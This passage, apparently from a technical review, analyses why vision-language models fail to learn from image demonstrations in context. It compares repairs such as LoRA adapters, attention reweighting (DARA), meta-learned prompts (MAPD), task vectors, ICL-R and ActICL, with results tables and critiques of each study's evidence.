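Attention from each demonstration's answer to its own image was scattered in the early layers, concentrated on the object the answer described in the middle layers, and spread out again in the later layers. This pattern was the same whether or not the model went on to answer the query correctly. In the middle layers, the last token of the query, where the model starts its answer, gave almost no attention to the demonstrations' answers or the objects they described. That attention rose sharply only in the late layers.

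They conclude that the model forms the rule in its middle layers but fails to carry it over to the query, because the rule is no longer clearly represented by the time the query's last token attends to the demonstrations. They found the same timing on 50 more realistic questions, after marking the relevant region of each picture by hand. In Gemma-3-12B, attention from answers to the marked regions was about 0.02 to 0.05 in layers 11 to 23, several times higher than to other regions. The query's attention to the demonstrations increased about tenfold, but only from around layer 29.

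The attention evidence does not establish this conclusion. When the answer "grey" attends to a grey object, the model has matched the word to the object, but it may not have inferred that grey is the answer because it is the odd colour. A model that had not inferred the rule could show the same attention peak.

The delay may not be a fault either. Later layers can still use the information that an answer's position gathered in the middle layers, so a model that works well might also gather information from the demonstrations first and apply it to the query later. All the layer-by-layer curves are for the image form. Matching curves for the text form, where the models do much better, would show whether the delay occurs only when the models do poorly.

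### Making attention to images uniform

To test whether attention to the images matters, the researchers gave every visual token the same attention weight. The model could then use only an average of the visual tokens, with no emphasis on the odd object.

| Model | Zero-shot | 4 shots | 4 shots, uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2% | 69.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43.6% | 78.5% | 52.2% |
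| Gemma-3-12B | 44.6% | 72.9% | 50.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.0% | 78.6% | 0.0% |

(The four-shot score for Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 63.6% in the comparison with text and is 69.1% here. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so neither number should be compared with results from the other table.)

Three of the models lost most or all of the benefit from demonstrations, so focused attention to images contributes to that benefit. Gemma-3-27B scored zero and seems to be broken, since a model that had only lost the rule would still be right about half the time.

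The test doesn't establish the researchers' claim that the middle layers are responsible. They describe changing attention to image tokens in general, not just in the middle layers or just to the demonstration images. A score near 50% could mean that the model still perceived the query but had lost the rule, or that it knew the rule but could no longer perceive the query well. Changing attention to the demonstration images alone, a few layers at a time, would show which is true.

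### Where a small adapter restores learning

Rostami added trainable weights to one part of a model at a time and checked whether the model could then learn from demonstrations. The experiments mainly used Qwen2-VL-2B, which identifies simple shapes perfectly with no demonstrations but fails to learn arbitrary labels for them.

He used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which keeps a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

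$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A.$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. For a 2,000 by 2,000 weight matrix, a rank of 8 means training 32,000 numbers and leaving the 4 million original weights unchanged. Rostami trained each adapter for 150 steps on prompts with eight demonstrations and arbitrary labels, then tested it on new queries. The table shows accuracy on arbitrary labels with 16 demonstrations, where chance is 0.25.

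| Adapter placed on | Shapes | CIFAR photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Connector | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Early third of the language model | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Middle third | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Late third | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| All language-model layers | 0.94 | 0.65 |

The rise from 0.39 to 0.91 came from an adapter on the connector alone, which is much smaller than the others. The early and late adapters are close in size, modifying 70 and 63 matrices, so the late adapter's failure is unlikely to be due to its size. Late layers can also learn other tasks. When Rostami trained adapters on a series of five ordinary classification tasks, the late ones had the highest average accuracy.

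With the connector's adapter, the model's accuracy on shapes rose from 0.18 with no demonstrations to 0.38 with two, 0.73 with four and 0.90 with eight, so it was using the demonstrations and not simply relying on a memorised label for each shape.

Transfer to other tasks is stronger evidence of a general improvement. Rostami trained a combined adapter on the connector, early and middle layers using only shapes. Without further training, accuracy on arbitrary labels rose from 0.34 to 0.71 for the CIFAR photographs and from 0.18 to 0.60 for clothing. Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved from 0.38 to 0.68 on the photographs and from 0.29 to 0.40 on clothing. InternVL3-2B, which has a different type of connector, improved less, from 0.22 to 0.36 on the photographs.

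Other results make the division between early and late layers less clear. Removing the connector's part of the combined adapter made almost no difference, so adapting the connector can restore learning but is not necessary. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a late adapter raised accuracy on the photographs to 0.59, well above the baseline, although a middle one reached 0.77. Rostami also tried to cause the failure in a model that learns well by training the same parts the opposite way, but this had only weak effects.

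### An unresolved training target

The paper gives two incompatible descriptions of what the adapters learned to output. Suppose the demonstrations label circles "alpha", and the query is a circle. Training rewards the answer "alpha" according to the equations, but the true class name, "circle", according to the description of the experiment. Only the released code can show which target Rostami used.

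The results don't fit either version neatly. If the target was "alpha", the early adapters' success makes sense, but it is odd that a late adapter trained the same way scored 0.08, when guessing among the four labels would give 0.25. If the target was "circle", a late adapter that had learned to output true names would score close to zero on a test that requires "alpha", but it is hard to see how an early adapter with the same target scored 0.96 on it.

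The same question applies to the combined adapter's results. A late-only version, also trained on shapes, scored 0.00 on shapes but 0.37 on clothing, about twice the baseline of 0.18. A model that could no longer use demonstrations would probably not improve on clothing. While the target remains uncertain, the late adapter's low scores are poor evidence of where the original fault lies.

### The repair, line by line

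Rostami builds the combined adapter into an algorithm called CIRCA. Its first four lines run once, and the rest run whenever someone uses the model on a new task.

1. Build training prompts from the shapes task, with arbitrary labels on the demonstrations.
2. Attach adapters to the connector and to the early and middle layers, and freeze all the original weights.
3. Train the adapters to lower the log loss on the query's answer. (The equation here uses the arbitrary label as the target.)
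4. Keep the adapted model for every later task.
5. For a new task, measure how often the model repeats the latest demonstration's label, using a small set of queries and several shot counts.
6. Choose $K^*$, the largest number of demonstrations for which this copy rate stays below a set limit.
7. Check whether the prompt has too little room for the demonstrations.
8. If so, process the demonstrations once and store their average effect on the model's internal vectors.
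9. Add the stored vector while the model answers the query, with no demonstrations in the prompt.
10. If there is enough room, go to the next line instead.
11. Put the first $K^*$ demonstrations in the prompt and answer the query.
12. End.

The stored effect in line 8 is a *task vector*, which Rostami computes as

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|} \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \big(H_\ell(S) - H_\ell(\varnothing)\big),$$

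where $H_\ell(S)$ is the vector at a fixed position in layer $\ell$ with the demonstrations present, $H_\ell(\varnothing)$ is the same vector without them, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of layers used.

Nearly all of the demonstrated benefit comes from the first four lines. In a head-to-head test using 16 demonstrations with arbitrary labels for CIFAR photographs, the adapter alone scored 0.78, the unmodified model 0.38, and the task vector 0.29. The copy-rate rule scored lower still.

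Rostami took that task vector from the unmodified model, although line 8 specifies the adapted one. He argues that it failed because a task vector can only pass on a computation that the model already performs, and Qwen2-VL-2B has not learned the labels. This is plausible, but one averaged vector may also be too crude to carry a four-way mapping. Computing the vector from the adapted model would help decide between the two explanations.

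### Whether the two studies agree

The two studies locate the fault in different places. Yu Wang and Li think the middle layers form the rule but the model then fails to apply it. Rostami thinks the connector and the early and middle layers never properly combine the demonstrations, and that the late layers only read out the result.

They may have studied different faults. In the odd-one-out task, the model chooses between two features it can already name, using familiar words, so the task mostly requires task recognition, whereas arbitrary labels require task learning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model with the largest gap between text and images, learned arbitrary labels in Rostami's tests, so it may not have the fault that his adapters repair.

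The methods also provide different evidence, since attention shows where a model gathers information, while a successful adapter shows where extra training can compensate for a weakness. An adapter on the connector changes the input to every later layer, so it could make up for a fault in any of them. For example, the late layers might be able to use colour only when the vectors represent it in a certain way. Training the connector to produce that representation would solve the problem, even though the fault was in the late layers.

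Both studies support the narrower claim that models can perceive the pictures and still fail to use the demonstrations, but neither shows exactly where the information is lost. A more direct test would be to run the text and image forms of the same item, copy internal vectors from the text run into the image run one layer at a time, and record which layers restore accuracy. Testing Rostami's adapters on the odd-one-out task would also show whether the two faults are the same.

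### Reweighting attention

The lightest repairs change how much attention the model gives to the demonstration images. Yu Wang and Li do this without any training. For each query, their method finds the layer where the demonstrations' answers attend to their images most narrowly, and marks the visual tokens that receive more than 1.5 times the average attention there. In later layers, it multiplies the query's attention to those tokens by a factor, usually 2, and rescales the total to one. If the marked tokens had 10% of the attention, they would then have about 18%. (The main text describes adding the earlier attention to the query's, but the appendix reports that multiplication worked better and is what the researchers used.)

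The gains were very small. On the odd-one-out task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 69.1% to 70.2% with four demonstrations, and the largest gain across four models and four tasks was 1.1 points. Three of the tasks had 290 test queries each, so one extra correct answer adds 0.34 points. In six of the 12 comparisons on these tasks, the gain was one correct answer, and in two there was no gain. The researchers also chose the multiplier and starting layer using the odd-one-out task.

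Finding the right layer took about 0.88 seconds per query, which raised the total time from 0.80 to 1.72 seconds. The improvement would probably be larger if failure to apply the rule were the main problem and this method corrected it. However, the method may correct that failure poorly.

DARA, which Chen and colleagues published with TrueMICL, learns the multipliers. In an attention head, let $s_{tj}$ be the score that position $t$ gives to position $j$ before the softmax turns scores into weights. DARA changes it to

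$$s'_{tj} = \begin{cases} f_i\, s_{tj} & \text{if } j \text{ is a token of image } i, \\ s_{tj} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each image has one factor $f_i$ per head, and every factor starts at 1. The method modifies only the first layer, so with four demonstrations, one query and 32 heads, it trains $5 \times 32 = 160$ numbers.

Before rescaling, a factor above 1 increases a token's weight if its score is positive and reduces it if the score is negative. With a factor of 1.27, a score of 2 becomes 2.54, which multiplies the weight by about 1.7, while a score of −2 becomes −2.54, which multiplies it by about 0.6. Such a factor therefore sharpens differences between an image's tokens as well as changing the image's total share of attention. In the researchers' example, the share going to images rose from 28% to 46.7%.

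Chen and colleagues train the factors separately for each task, on its small support set, and keep four demonstrations in the prompt. Their headline gain is up to 10%. Averaged over TrueMICL's seven tasks, the results were:

| Model | Random demonstrations | LoRA of similar size | DARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 77.7% | 80.2% | 83.0% |
| Idefics3-8B | 42.0% | 45.4% | 48.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 44.6% | 48.7% | 52.8% |

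DARA is impressive for its size, but an ordinary LoRA adapter can do much better. On operator induction, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 67.3% with random demonstrations, 72.7% with DARA and 93.3% with LoRA in a stronger configuration. Adding DARA to LoRA in that configuration raised the score only to 94.7%. The main reason to choose DARA is that it has very few parameters to train and store.

Factors trained on one TrueMICL task usually helped a little on others, by up to 4.7 points, but made no difference on VQAv2. Forcing half of the heads to ignore text completely made the output incoherent. In *Make LVLMs Focus*, Li, Yang and colleagues propose another way to adjust attention to suit the context, which needs no additional training.

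### Learned prompts and gradient steps

Gupta and colleagues designed their method, MAPD, to filter out irrelevant image detail. It replaces the connector with a small attention network that condenses each image into a fixed number of vectors. The network does this using *soft prompts*, learned vectors that don't correspond to any words.

*Meta-learning* prepares this network for new tasks by training it on many small practice tasks. For each practice task, the network takes a few gradient steps on a support set, and training then adjusts its starting weights so that the updated network does well on separate queries. For a new task, the network takes up to 30 gradient steps on the support set, updating about 24 million weights, and the model then answers queries without any demonstrations in the prompt.

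The results section gives the often-quoted 21.2% advantage over in-context learning as the average benefit of gradient steps, not as MAPD's lead over the best alternative. On four VL-ICL tasks, MAPD averaged 45.9%, which is still a large lead of 16 points over the 29.9% average of the best version that used in-context learning.

| Task | Best average in-context version | MAPD |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up names | 51.1% | 77.9% |
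| Operator induction | 20.6% | 47.7% |
| Counting | 24.1% | 31.4% |
| Reading highlighted text | 23.8% | 26.4% |

The researchers built the base model for all these versions from LLaVA and trained it on single-image examples, which may have put in-context learning at a disadvantage. Newer models already name objects well from a few demonstrations.

MAPD also beat the best LoRA set-up by an average of 7.7 points with the same limit of 30 steps, which suggests that learning a good starting point helps, in addition to having weights to adjust. However, MAPD needs extra computation for every new support set. A query therefore takes longer than with in-context learning if it is the only one using its support set, but many queries with the same support set can share that computation.

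### Replacing demonstrations with their internal effects

A task vector tries to keep the benefit of demonstrations without keeping them in the prompt. Qiu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ICL-R*, show why a single added vector may miss part of that benefit. In one attention head, let $A_0$ and $V_0$ be the attention weights and the vectors they combine when the prompt contains only the query. With demonstrations, the query's part becomes $A_0 + \Delta A$ and $V_0 + \Delta V$, and the demonstrations contribute $A_D V_D$ directly. The change in the head's output is then

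$$\Delta A\, V_0 + A_0\, \Delta V + \Delta A\, \Delta V + A_D V_D.$$

The terms come from multiplying out $(A_0 + \Delta A)(V_0 + \Delta V)$, subtracting $A_0 V_0$ and adding the demonstrations' part.

A made-up example, with single numbers in place of vectors, shows how these effects combine. Suppose the query has two tokens with values 2 and 4, and the head gives each a weight of 0.5, so the output is 3. Adding a demonstration to the prompt lowers the weights on the query tokens to 0.2 and 0.4, raises the second token's value to 5, and puts the remaining weight of 0.4 on a demonstration token with value 10. The output is now 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4.

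| Part of the change | Amount |
|---|---|
| Different weights on the query's tokens | −1.0 |
| Different values at those tokens | +0.5 |
| Interaction of the two | −0.1 |
| Information directly from the demonstration | +4.0 |
| Total | +3.4 |

Adding 3.4 would reproduce the output exactly for this query, but another query could need a different amount. *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks* (Jiang, 2025) therefore gives each attention head its own shift vector and adjusts that vector's strength for each query.

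ICL-R goes further by training small modules that adjust the attention weights and the values separately. The modules also reduce the total attention weight on the query's tokens, which would otherwise rise from 0.6 to 1 when the demonstrations are removed. During training, a frozen copy of the model receives the demonstrations and the query, while the version with the new modules receives only the query. The modules are trained to make this version answer correctly and match the frozen copy's internal states.

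On four question-answering and perception benchmarks, Idefics2 averaged 54.5% with no demonstrations, 63.1% with eight in the prompt and 71.7% with ICL-R. ICL-R needed about 98% fewer arithmetic operations than a 32-shot prompt and took 82% less time.

ICL-R can beat the demonstrations it imitates because it also trains on correct answers. In an experiment with Idefics-9B on VQAv2, training on the answers alone gave 44.3%. Adding internal states from the frozen model without demonstrations raised this to 52.7%, and using states from the model with demonstrations raised it to 57.1%. The demonstrations therefore added about four points.

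ICL-R's accuracy on VQAv2 varied by only 0.125 points when the number of demonstrations used in training ranged from 4 to 48. Qiu and colleagues present this as robustness, but it also suggests that the trained modules depend little on which evidence the demonstrations provide. In all the benchmarks, the query can usually be answered without demonstrations, so the results don't show whether ICL-R can store a new rule such as an arbitrary naming system.

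### Training a model to choose and use demonstrations

In *ActICL*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) train a model to choose its own set of demonstrations. For each query, the model can search the candidate pool, read promising examples in full, add or remove demonstrations, and decide when it has enough. The same model or another one then answers the query in a fresh call, with the chosen demonstrations in the prompt.

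Training has two stages. The model first imitates its own successful runs, about 4,000 for each base model. Reinforcement learning then rewards support sets that lead to correct answers and subtracts a penalty for the tokens used. Across seven benchmarks and three base models, ActICL beat standard similarity search by 10.2 points with four demonstrations and by 11.6 when the model could choose the number. With that choice, it beat the strongest earlier method by 4.4 points.

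Part of this gain comes from better demonstrations. When Li and colleagues gave ActICL's four-shot support sets to GPT-5.6-Sol, with its weights unchanged, accuracy on three benchmarks was 3.5 points higher than with standard retrieval. The trained models also became better at using demonstrations they had not chosen. With fixed demonstrations, they beat models trained with LoRA for the same tasks by 2.2 points. ActICL takes far more compute to train than the other repairs, and each query needs several model calls before the answer.

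### Which repairs still condition on the support set

A repair can leave the weights alone, change them once before any support set arrives, or change them for each new task:

| Repair | What it changes | Main cost | How the support set affects the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu Wang and Li's reweighting | Attention during the answer | About twice the time per query | Through the prompt, with the original weights |
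| Task vector | Internal vectors during the answer | One pass over the demonstrations | Through a stored vector, with the original weights |
| Rostami's adapter | About 1% of the weights | One short training run | Through the prompt, with new fixed weights |
| ActICL | The model's weights and the choice of demonstrations | Two training stages and a search per query | Through the prompt, with new fixed weights |
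| DARA | About 160 attention factors | Training for each task | Through the prompt, after fine-tuning on the task |
| MAPD | About 24 million weights | Up to 30 gradient steps per support set | Through the updated weights |
| ICL-R | Small modules inside the model | Training for each benchmark | Through the trained modules |

Yu Wang and Li's method, like task vectors, still conditions fixed weights on $S$. Rostami's adapter and ActICL finish fine-tuning before the user supplies a new task. The model then answers from $p_{\theta'}(y \mid x, S)$, where $\theta'$ is the same for every support set. MAPD and ICL-R are ordinary fine-tuning, because the examples affect the answer only through trained weights. DARA combines fine-tuning with in-context learning, since it trains on a task and then still uses demonstrations from that task.

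The difference matters when the user changes the rule. If a factory swaps two part numbers, a model with Rostami's adapter needs only a new prompt, and a task vector needs one new pass over the demonstrations. MAPD has to repeat its gradient steps, and ICL-R has to retrain its modules. DARA's factors might still work with the new labels in the prompt, but the factory would have to check.
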